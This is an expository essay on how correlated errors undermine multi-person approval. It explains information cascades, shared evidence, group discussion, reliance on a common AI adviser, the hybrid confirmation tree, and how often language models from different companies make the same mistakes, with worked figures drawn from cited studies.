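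The smallest case, with two approvers, can be worked out exactly. Each document they read points to the right answer 70% of the time, and at each step there is a 50% chance that they read the same document. Each approver decides once the documents favoring one answer outnumber those favoring the other by two. Individually, each approver is right 84.5% of the time. The first to decide is right 82.4% of the time and the second 86.5%, although both feel equally sure. If they finish together, a coin toss settles who counts as first.

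When one approver has decided and a colleague is still undecided, the colleague has probably seen evidence that points the other way. If the shared documents are misleading, they push everyone towards the wrong answer, and the approver whose private documents agree with them decides first. The others take longer because their private documents contradict the shared ones. If the shared documents are right, private evidence usually agrees with them, and the two approvers tend to finish together. The effect is largest when about half the evidence is shared, and it disappears when all of it is, because everyone then decides at the same moment.

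Asking several early deciders doesn't solve the problem. Stickler and colleagues found that a majority vote among the first fifth of the group was only modestly more accurate than the first decision. Even a weak correlation in the evidence could make that vote less accurate than the decision of one member chosen at random.

An organisation that sends a request to ten eligible approvers and acts on the first two replies would do better to choose the two in advance, because a person picked before the evidence arrives has the accuracy of someone working alone. However, Stickler and colleagues assume ideal reasoners of equal ability, and they note that people with better information tend to decide early and may be more accurate. In an office, the quickest reply may come from the approver who knows the subject best or from one who replied without opening the attachment.

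### When approvers see each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 people gave numerical answers to factual questions and could revise them over five rounds. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw the full list, and a control group saw neither. The answers of those who saw others' answers converged, but their collective error did not improve. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on that range was more likely to be misled. People became more confident as their answers converged, although they were no more accurate.

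When approvers' estimates converge, their decision can get worse even if the average estimate stays the same. Suppose a proposal would lose $15 million and the policy is to refuse anything that would lose more than $14 million. Three approvers separately estimate the loss at $8 million, $12 million and $16 million. The third refuses, which stops the proposal because approval must be unanimous. If they see each other's figures first and revise them to $11 million, $12 million and $13 million, the average is still $12 million and the estimates are on average closer to the truth, but all three approve.

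Convergence would have helped if the true loss had been $12 million, because it would have removed the third approver's mistaken refusal. Whether sharing estimates improves a decision therefore depends on where the estimates start. Under a unanimity rule, sharing estimates tends to turn refusals into approvals, so an organisation gets fewer wrong refusals but more wrong approvals, much as it would if it lowered the threshold.

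How an error reaches the group also matters. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Each person saw an accurate thermometer, which the researchers had said might be unreliable, and from the second round also saw the others' previous estimates. Some groups saw these estimates as entered. In others, the researchers added a random error separately for each reader. In the rest, they added the error before storing the estimate, so several readers could see the same wrong number.

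The groups with errors in the common record spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value than the other groups, although they did not follow their peers any more closely. Separate misreadings partly cancel when four people average what they have heard, but an error in the record reaches all three colleagues. In a group of N people, an error in the record therefore adds N − 1 times as much variance to the group's signal as separate misreadings of the same size, or three times as much in a group of four. Separate misreadings sometimes helped groups to correct themselves. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.016 for the main comparison and p = 0.025 for how often a wrong common signal arose), and estimating a temperature is very different from approving a payment. Still, the result suggests that organisations should check a figure more carefully before entering it in the file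 every approver reads than they check any one approver's notes.

### Signing in sequence

Seeing earlier decisions, even without the reasons for them, can lead later approvers to ignore what they know. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose approvers like those in the strategic-voting example, with private impressions that are right 70% of the time, sign one after another. If the first two people consent based on their own impressions, the odds are 5.4 to 1 that the proposal is sound. A third person's private doubt lowers the odds to 2.3 to 1, which still favors the proposal, so that person signs anyway. Because the third person would have signed with either impression, the signature adds no information, and the fourth person is in the same position and signs too.

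When approval must be unanimous, five approvers who behave like this pass 9% of harmful proposals, the same share as two would. Five approvers who voted honestly would pass only 0.24%.

The cascade is easier to stop when the possible harm is large. A third approver with a doubt should refuse if a harmful proposal would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, and the same threshold applies to every later approver. But this works only if later approvers realise that some of the earlier signatures add no information. A fifth approver who treats all four earlier signatures as independent judgments will refuse only if the harm is more than about 13 times the benefit. Stickler and colleagues note that people often neglect correlation in this way.

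An organisation can prevent cascades by hiding earlier decisions until everyone has recorded their own. This is the blind check recommended in nurses' guidelines, and it adds little delay when approvers can work at the same time.

### What discussion can add

Hiding approvers' decisions from one another keeps one person's errors from spreading to the rest, but it also stops them from sharing what they know. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. Averaging four of these group answers gave a more accurate result than averaging the thousands of individual ones.

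Much of the apparent conflict with Lorenz and colleagues probably comes from the information participants got from each other, though the experiments also varied in other ways. Lorenz's participants saw numbers without any reasons. The groups of five could explain how they had reached an answer, so a person with a good method could persuade the others to drop a bad one. Both experiments used questions with numerical answers, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel in a way that consents and refusals don't.

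How much approvers gain by discussing a proposal depends on their threshold rule. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the three independent approvers in the running example let through 73 of every 10,000 harmful proposals. If anyone who spots a flaw can demonstrate it to the other two, the number falls to about one. Under unanimity, anyone who spots a flaw can already stop the proposal alone, so discussion doesn't help in such cases. It can do harm, because if a lone objector always gives way to two colleagues, the 3-of-3 rule becomes a 2-of-3 rule and lets through 73 harmful proposals instead of about one.

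When approval must be unanimous, discussion helps most if no approver alone knows enough to refuse. The treasurer may know that a supplier changed its bank details last week, the auditor that the supplier has complained about a missing payment, and the lawyer that someone has been impersonating the supplier's staff. Each fact might seem harmless by itself, but together they are a reason to stop the payment.

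Groups are bad at bringing out facts that only some members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of small groups different information about candidates for a student office, so that only the pooled information showed who was best. The groups tended to talk about what everybody already knew and often chose someone else. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups whose members held different pieces of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of it.

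Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, a fact that m people know comes up with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If each approver has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up in 66% of discussions and a fact known to only one comes up in 30%. If the group needs three facts, each known to only one approver, to stop the payment, all three come up in only 2.7% of discussions. People also tend to find a fact more convincing when others confirm it, which gives the shared facts a further advantage.

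### Judging first and talking afterwards

These results favour having each approver first judge alone and write down a decision, the reasons for it and anything relevant that the others may not know. The group then exchanges facts and reasons before anyone announces a decision, with junior members speaking first, and each person decides again. Only the first decisions should count as separate evidence, since the second ones are bound to be correlated. An approver who withdraws a refusal should name the fact that changed their mind, and should keep the refusal if the only reason to withdraw it is that the others seemed sure.

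This takes time, and few organisations would want to do it for every invoice. It suits acts that are hard to undo and cases where approvers have different knowledge. When they have all read the same file and know nothing else, talking can correct individual misreadings but not errors in the file itself, as Dietrich and List's shared-evidence model predicts.

Citibank's three reviewers might have caught their mistake this way if each had first written down how much money should leave the bank. All three would presumably have written $7.8 million, and anyone who compared that with the total the software was about to send would have seen the difference. If Bybit's signers had written down the correct destination, they would have found no discrepancy, because their screens showed the same one.

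## Does advice from the same AI make approvers err together?

Approvers share a source of error, as Citibank's three reviewers did, when they all ask the same AI system about a proposal before deciding. But the AI may be right more often than any of the approvers.

### Three approvers with one adviser

Suppose an AI endorses 3% of harmful proposals and advises against the rest. Three approvers each read its advice and then decide alone. Each passes 80% of the harmful proposals that the AI endorses and 1% of the others, so each errs on 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.01, or 3.4%, of harmful proposals. That is better than the 5% of the unaided approvers in the running example. But all three consent to

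$$0.03 \times 0.8^{3} + 0.97 \times 0.01^{3} \approx 0.0154$$

or 1.5%. This is about 120 times the 0.0125% that three unaided approvers would pass if their errors were independent, although each advised approver has the better individual record. Compared with unaided approvers who share a 2% blind spot, and who together pass 2.0%, the advised group does slightly better.

That slight gain depends on which harmful proposals the AI endorses. The 1.5% figure is based on the assumptions that the AI advises against everything in the approvers' blind spot and that they nearly always follow its advice. If the blind spot lies within the 3% of harmful proposals that the AI endorses, nobody warns the approvers about it. The three then pass 2.5% of harmful proposals, even though each one's own error rate is still 3.8%. The next table gives the number of harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that get through.

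| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Unaided, independent errors | Unaided, 2% blind spot | Same AI, which advises against the blind spot | Same AI, which endorses the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 337 | 377 |
| 2 | 25 | 209 | 193 | 265 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 200 | 154 | 251 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 200 | 32 | 211 |

In the fourth column, ten approvers do much better than three because each has an independent one-in-five chance of rejecting a wrong endorsement. Assuming independence is probably optimistic, since some wrong answers convince almost anyone. If every approver accepted half of the AI's wrong endorsements, and each had an independent 60% chance of accepting any of the others, the average acceptance rate would still be 80%, but ten approvers would pass 151 harmful proposals instead of 32.

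If the AI's advice is the only thing that links the approvers, their error correlation is

$$r=\frac{a(1-a)(s-t)^2}{e(1-e)}$$

where a is the share of harmful proposals that the AI endorses, s and t are an approver's chances of passing a harmful proposal with and without that endorsement, and e is the approver's overall error rate. Here r is 0.56, compared with 0.39 for the approvers with the blind spot. The advised group therefore has the higher correlation and still passes fewer harmful proposals, because its members err less often and no proposal is certain to fool them all. Anyone who chose between the two groups by correlation alone would choose the worse one.

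Whether the AI helps depends on how correlated the approvers' errors already were, how often the AI is wrong and how often they follow it. If they follow wrong endorsements 80% of the time, the AI improves on the group with the blind spot as long as it endorses less than 3.9% of harmful proposals. To match three independent approvers, it could endorse only about one in 4,100 harmful proposals.

### A panel that copies its adviser

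Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, model reliance on an AI as copying. Each panel member first chooses an answer alone. The AI then gives its own answer, and each member adopts it with a fixed probability or otherwise keeps the original choice. The example above fits this model closely. If approvers who independently err 5% of the time copy the AI 80% of the time, they approve 81% of the harmful proposals it endorses and 1% of the harmful proposals it doesn't.

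In their panel, the answer with the most votes wins. They borrow a version of Condorcet's theorem for groups that an outside voice influences, and it holds only if the probability of copying stays below

$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

where Δ is how much more likely members are, on average, to choose the right answer than any wrong one. If members are right 65% of the time and wrong 35%, Δ is 0.3 and the limit is 23%. When the AI is wrong and more than 23% of members copy it, the wrong answer can expect a majority, and a larger panel only makes that majority more certain.

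Below the limit, Karge and colleagues calculate a minimum chance that the panel is right. For 50 people choosing among three answers, with Δ at 0.3, that minimum is 79% without an AI. If the AI is right 20% of the time and each person copies it 10% of the time, the minimum falls to 16%. These are worst-case figures. The minimum falls even if the AI is always right, because the proof allows for an adviser that supports every wrong answer along with the right one. The formula therefore cannot show whether a particular AI helps a panel, but it does show that a little copying can remove much of the panel's margin for error.

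When approval must be unanimous, the number of people who resist the AI matters less than whether anyone does.

### How often people follow wrong answers

The 80% in the example is close to an experimental result. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments in which people could consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning and knowledge questions. In one experiment with 359 participants, people followed ChatGPT's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

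Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI model used in the experiments nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76.

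Financial incentives helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, people consulted the AI less often and answered correctly 17% of the time instead of 10%. Reminding them of the stakes before every question raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same incentives but no AI. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared on screen unrequested.

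This matters for approvers because "I don't know" is normally a reason not to sign, and when approval must be unanimous, one such answer stops the proposal. If three approvers independently behaved like the participants who declined 44% of questions, at least one would decline 82% of the time. With the AI available, that would fall to 9%. However, the experiments used film questions with ten cents at stake, which is very different from approving an irreversible payment. The researchers also picked a model that was bad at their questions, and some stronger models often answered most of them correctly. The experiments measure what people do when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

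People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. Some participants had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

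Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for its assigned answer, and its conversations persuaded people more than simply stating the answer did. An AI that is mistaken but hasn't been told to persuade might mislead fewer people. But the lesson about feedback probably still applies. An approver soon learns if an AI misreads invoices, because suppliers complain. If it reads invoices well but misjudges a kind of proposal that comes up once in five years, the approver will still trust it because of its record on invoices.

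How readily approvers follow the AI has a large effect on how many harmful proposals pass, because all three approvers must be misled. If the AI endorses 3% of harmful proposals and approvers follow it 80% of the time, the three pass 154 of every 10,000 harmful proposals. If they follow it 48% of the time, they pass 33. A single approver's errors fall proportionally much less, from 337 to 241.

### Novices reading lung scans

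These experiments measured only how often one person accepts a wrong answer. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also measured how often several people make the same mistake. It reports two experiments with 576 medical novices at a teaching hospital in China, who judged whether nodules on lung scans were malignant. The AI marked the nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, and in the first experiment it also listed features such as volume and density. The AI judged 25 of the 30 test scans correctly.

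In the first experiment, 336 novices had AI help during a 25-minute training workshop, during the test, during both or not at all. The novices did not meet, but in the analysis the researchers formed every possible group of three within each condition and took the majority answer for each scan. They compared the majority's accuracy with what the same three people would have reached if their errors had been independent.

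| AI help | One person | Majority of three | Majority of three, if errors were independent | Others, out of 83, who misread the same scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 47 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 41 |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 26 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 21 |

The last column averages over each person's errors. When an unaided novice misread a scan, on average 47 of the 83 others in the same condition had misread it too. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about 27. Among novices with AI help during the test, the number was 26, close to the 20 that independence would give. Voting achieved 35% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed among unaided novices, 76% among those with AI help during the test, and 26% among those who had the AI only in training. The last group became more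 accurate individually, but a second and third opinion added less.

The same AI made people's errors less alike. The worked example allows for this result, though the two seem to conflict, because its advised group did better than its group with the blind spot. The unaided novices' errors were far from independent, because some scans misled most of them, and the AI was right about most scans. Novices also resisted the AI when it was wrong, and those who had it only during the test disagreed with its wrong answers 67% of the time. If approvers in the example likewise followed wrong endorsements only a third of the time, three of them would pass 11 harmful proposals in 10,000 instead of 154.

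Correct advice on hard scans may not be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, which tested 240 new novices, one group had AI help for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, individuals in this group were right 87.7% of the time and majorities of three were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% and 82.1% for novices who had never used the AI. The group with earlier help was also closer to its independence benchmark. He and colleagues think that using the AI on real cases lets each person compare its reading with their own and develop an individual approach, whereas an AI-assisted workshop teaches everyone to read scans the same way. A third group, whose workshop showed only the nodule and the AI's probability of cancer, again became more accurate without becoming more independent.

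Novices who had AI help only during the test missed 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for unaided novices. This is a serious concern for approvers because calling a malignant nodule benign is the counterpart of a wrong approval. The novices with AI help were still more accurate overall because they raised many fewer false alarms. Novices who had the AI in both phases missed 17%, but the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance. The majority results combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often three advised people would all have cleared the same cancer.

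The participants also had good reasons to think for themselves. They could see the whole scan, the researchers had told them that the AI made mistakes, and the top 3% won a prize. An approver who reads an AI's summary instead of the file has nothing to check the advice against. The AI got only five of the test scans wrong, which is few for judging how people respond to its errors.

### Does the AI share people's blind spots?

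In the first table, approvers with a blind spot make fewer joint errors when the same AI advises them and warns them about it, and more when it advises them without the warning. An AI that learned from what people have written may well have learned their mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for evidence of this in three studies of forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

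In the first study, three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 questions whose answers were already known. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who know nothing and vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86 if half the events happened.

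The second study tested whether people had begun to adopt the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before that month with its forecasts from after 1 February 2023. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

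The test could easily have missed a real effect, since Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size observed and that doing so reliably would take about 500 questions. The forecasters were also unusually good, with errors well below those of the best model, so they had little reason to defer. Spiro also used later models than anyone could have consulted in February 2023. The result is weak evidence about approvers who ask a current system about a subject they don't know well.

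The third study compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance that something would happen by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases and could reinforce them. The resemblance disappeared in later questions, but with five topics and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be chance. Spiro's conclusion is still plausible, and if it is right, approvers would be closer to the last column of the first table than the designers of an approval process might hope.

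### Asking people and the AI separately

An organisation can use an AI's judgment without letting it influence anyone. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person often doesn't have to judge the case.

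*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. Nobody had worked in a tree, so the researchers simulated it by pairing the judgments of people who had worked without the AI. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

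The reason lies in what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Let h be a person's accuracy and m the AI's, and let u and w be the chances that someone who disagrees with the AI gives in when it is right and when it is wrong. If errors are independent, the two methods have accuracies

$$\text{tree} = hm + h^2(1-m) + (1-h)mh$$

$$\text{advice} = hm + h(1-m)(1-w) + (1-h)mu$$

The first term, where both are right from the start, is the same for the tree and for advice. When the AI is right and the person is wrong, the tree depends on the second person's accuracy, h, and advice depends on the first person's chance of changing their mind, u. When the AI is wrong and the person is right, the tree again depends on h, and advice depends on the first person's chance of rejecting the wrong advice, 1 − w. Berger and colleagues estimate that people accepted correct advice only 34% of the time,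 while a separate tie-breaker sided with the AI in such cases 71% of the time. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree gained more than it lost compared with advice.

This evidence seems to conflict with the experiments in which people followed wrong answers 80% of the time. Much of the difference is probably that the 80% who resisted the wrong answers already had a correct answer of their own, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about an unfamiliar question may not have one. Approvers who first write down a decision are more like the people who resisted.

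Explaining the AI's answer did not remove the tree's advantage. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse all came from a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the tie-breaker was hardly better than chance.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tree with a majority vote of three people. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Its advantage is greatest when people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble the AI's, because the AI then replaces a human vote that would have added little information. This benefit disappears if people and the AI err on the same cases.

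### Rare and novel proposals

The tree's success depends on the AI being right most of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. By these estimates, the tree does better than advice only if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases. An AI might easily exceed that rate on proposals in general but fall below it on unfamiliar kinds of harmful proposals. Some of the ten datasets, such as the deepfake videos and the hotel reviews, were split evenly between the two categories. But when harmful proposals are rare, an AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it wrongly approves them, just as it is for a human approver.

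The tree also weakens the approval rule. A harmful proposal goes ahead if one person and the AI both approve it, and a tie-breaker can overrule a correct refusal by either of them. If the tie-breaker misses the same harm as the first approver, the two will outvote the AI's correct refusal.

The next table shows how many harmful proposals out of 10,000 pass under five arrangements, again for approvers with the 2% blind spot. The AI endorses 3% of harmful proposals throughout. Every arrangement requires three approvers to consent except the tree, which uses at most two. The third row assumes that approvers give in to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, the rates found in the ten datasets, and that each approver reacts to the advice independently.

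| How approvers use the AI | AI advises against the whole blind spot | AI endorses the whole blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 200 | 200 |
| They see its advice first and follow wrong endorsements 80% of the time | 154 | 251 |
| They decide first, then see its advice and may change their minds | 61 | 201 |
| Confirmation tree | 227 | 215 |
| It judges separately, and its refusal stops the proposal | practically 0 | 200 |

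The tree does worse than three unaided approvers in both columns, so its good results with medical images do not carry over to an act where the main danger is a wrong approval. The separate judgment still helps if the AI's refusal counts the same as any approver's. A real AI would fall between the two columns. If it endorsed 3% of the proposals in the blind spot, the same share as elsewhere, the last arrangement would let through 6 harmful proposals in 10,000.

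An AI that can block proposals will also block some sound ones. If it refuses 5% of sound proposals, independently of the approvers' refusals, adding it to three approvers raises the share of sound proposals blocked from 14.3% to 18.5%. These extra refusals are easier to accept for an irreversible act than for a routine payment.

The arrangements differ most when the AI faces an unfamiliar kind of proposal. Suppose it endorses 30% of the harmful ones but still advises against those in the approvers' blind spot. Approvers who see its advice first and follow it as before jointly pass 15.4% of the harmful proposals, nearly eight times the share they would pass unaided. The tree passes 3.9%. If the AI judges separately and every approver must still consent, the figure stays at or below 2.0%, as long as the approvers are as careful as before.

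## Does consulting different AI systems restore independence?

An AI that endorses a harmful proposal can mislead every approver who consults it. One possible remedy is to give each approver an AI from a different company. In the earlier example, three approvers who consult the same AI, which endorses 3% of harmful proposals, together pass 154 of every 10,000 such proposals. If each approver had a separate AI with the same error rate, and the AIs erred independently, fewer than one in 10,000 would get through. How well the remedy works depends on how often AIs from different companies make the same mistakes.

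### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13%.

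On Helm, sharing a company raised a pair of models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 13.5 points, from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or an underlying architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy. An organisation that buys the most accurate model from each of three companies may therefore be buying models that tend to make the same mistakes.

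Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the agreement may not all be error. The models came from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newest, such as Llama 3.3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, date from 2024.

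Approvers can only consent or refuse, so the relevant figure is how often two AIs are wrong about the same proposal. The rate at which the AIs agree when both are wrong does not measure this.

### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli tested this with nine models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

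| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation between two models | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Majority accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual majority accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective votes from ten people | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The majority vote fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent models would have achieved. It beat the best single model on only one dataset, MNLI, by 0.2 points, which Kohli attributes to noise. But finding the best model requires knowing the right answers, so a panel still has some value for an organisation that cannot tell which model to trust. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the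 gap to independent models.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, or 5.1%. Given their individual error rates, which average 32%, all nine would be wrong on about 4 items in 100,000 if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51 items the models gave different wrong labels, so someone reading all the answers would have seen a disagreement, whereas nine mistaken approvals would show none.

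The human figures in the table need more careful interpretation because Kohli did not follow individual annotators across items. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 and treated the people who gave them as interchangeable. By the effective-number formula, the results correspond to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, less than half the models' figure. The errors of two colleagues with the same training might well be more correlated than those of two random strangers. The comparison also favours people because the majority human label defines the right answer. If most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong.

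Choosing one model per company did not help. Kohli kept the best model from each of the seven companies and found 1.9 effective votes, fewer than with all nine models. Models from the same company had a mean error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. The least similar pair had a correlation of 0.16, so the choice of models still matters a good deal.

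Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

The models in Kohli's study all date from 2024 or 2025, and they made far more errors than anyone would accept from an adviser on irreversible acts. Spiro's forecasting study supports the same conclusion. It found a correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models, although its measure overstates how alike the models are.

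### Fifteen models and Colombian law

A benchmark with newer models gives a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 and WizardLM-2. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Three other models also beat the majority vote.

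Weak models alone cannot explain the result. The weakest scored only 0.577, but 15 independent models with these accuracies would have reached about 0.98 by majority vote. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Suppose the same 305 questions were harmful proposals, a wrong answer meant consent, and a unanimity rule required all 15 models to consent. Only 5 proposals would have passed, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if the questions were sound proposals and a wrong answer meant refusal, the same rule would have approved only the 95 that every model got right and blocked the other 69%. With so many models, letting one dissenter stop a harmful proposal also leads to very many wrong refusals.

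Every model answered the same five questions incorrectly. Four of the questions had ambiguous wording, depended on a contested doctrine, or had "both" or "none" as the correct answer. The fifth asked about a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and consulting AIs from 15 companies does not help if they all lack the same document.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the strongest ones clustered together regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so this clustering is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems.

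### Why different companies' models err alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may learn the same misconceptions. Companies also use similar fine-tuning methods, and some models share an architecture or are built from one another. Any of these could produce common errors. In Kohli's study, the label "contradiction" accounts for 51% of the mistakes made when all the models were wrong but only 16.5% of the correct answers, which suggests that they all acquired the same bias. The rise in correlation with step-by-step reasoning suggests that the models also learned similar ways of reasoning.

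Kim and colleagues, Kohli, and Manrique and colleagues all compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, so their results don't isolate a cause of the shared errors. Isolating one would mean training models that differ in a single respect, such as their training text, and comparing their errors. Accurate models might also agree on wrong answers because of the questions themselves rather than any similarity between the models. Once a model stops making avoidable mistakes, the questions it still gets wrong are those with a very plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key, and other good models will miss those as well.

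Kohli tested whether difficulty explains the models' joint errors, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model of program failures. Disagreement among the 100 people served as the measure of difficulty. On MNLI, sorting items into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the majority vote's actual performance and the performance predicted if errors were independent. Ten levels explained 13.5%. The models apparently often fail together on items that people don't find hard.

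Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together without knowing how their makers trained them. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers with a compression program. Such a program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

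$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Two answers that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,700 bytes together have a distance of 0.7. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remainder reflects the order of the text, and they interpret it as a sign of how differently two models generate their answers.

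Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure failed together less often on all ten unrelated benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average rank correlation between distance and failing together was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The chance-corrected rate of common failure was 0.167 for the closest pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the pairs furthest apart. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning showed no such drop.

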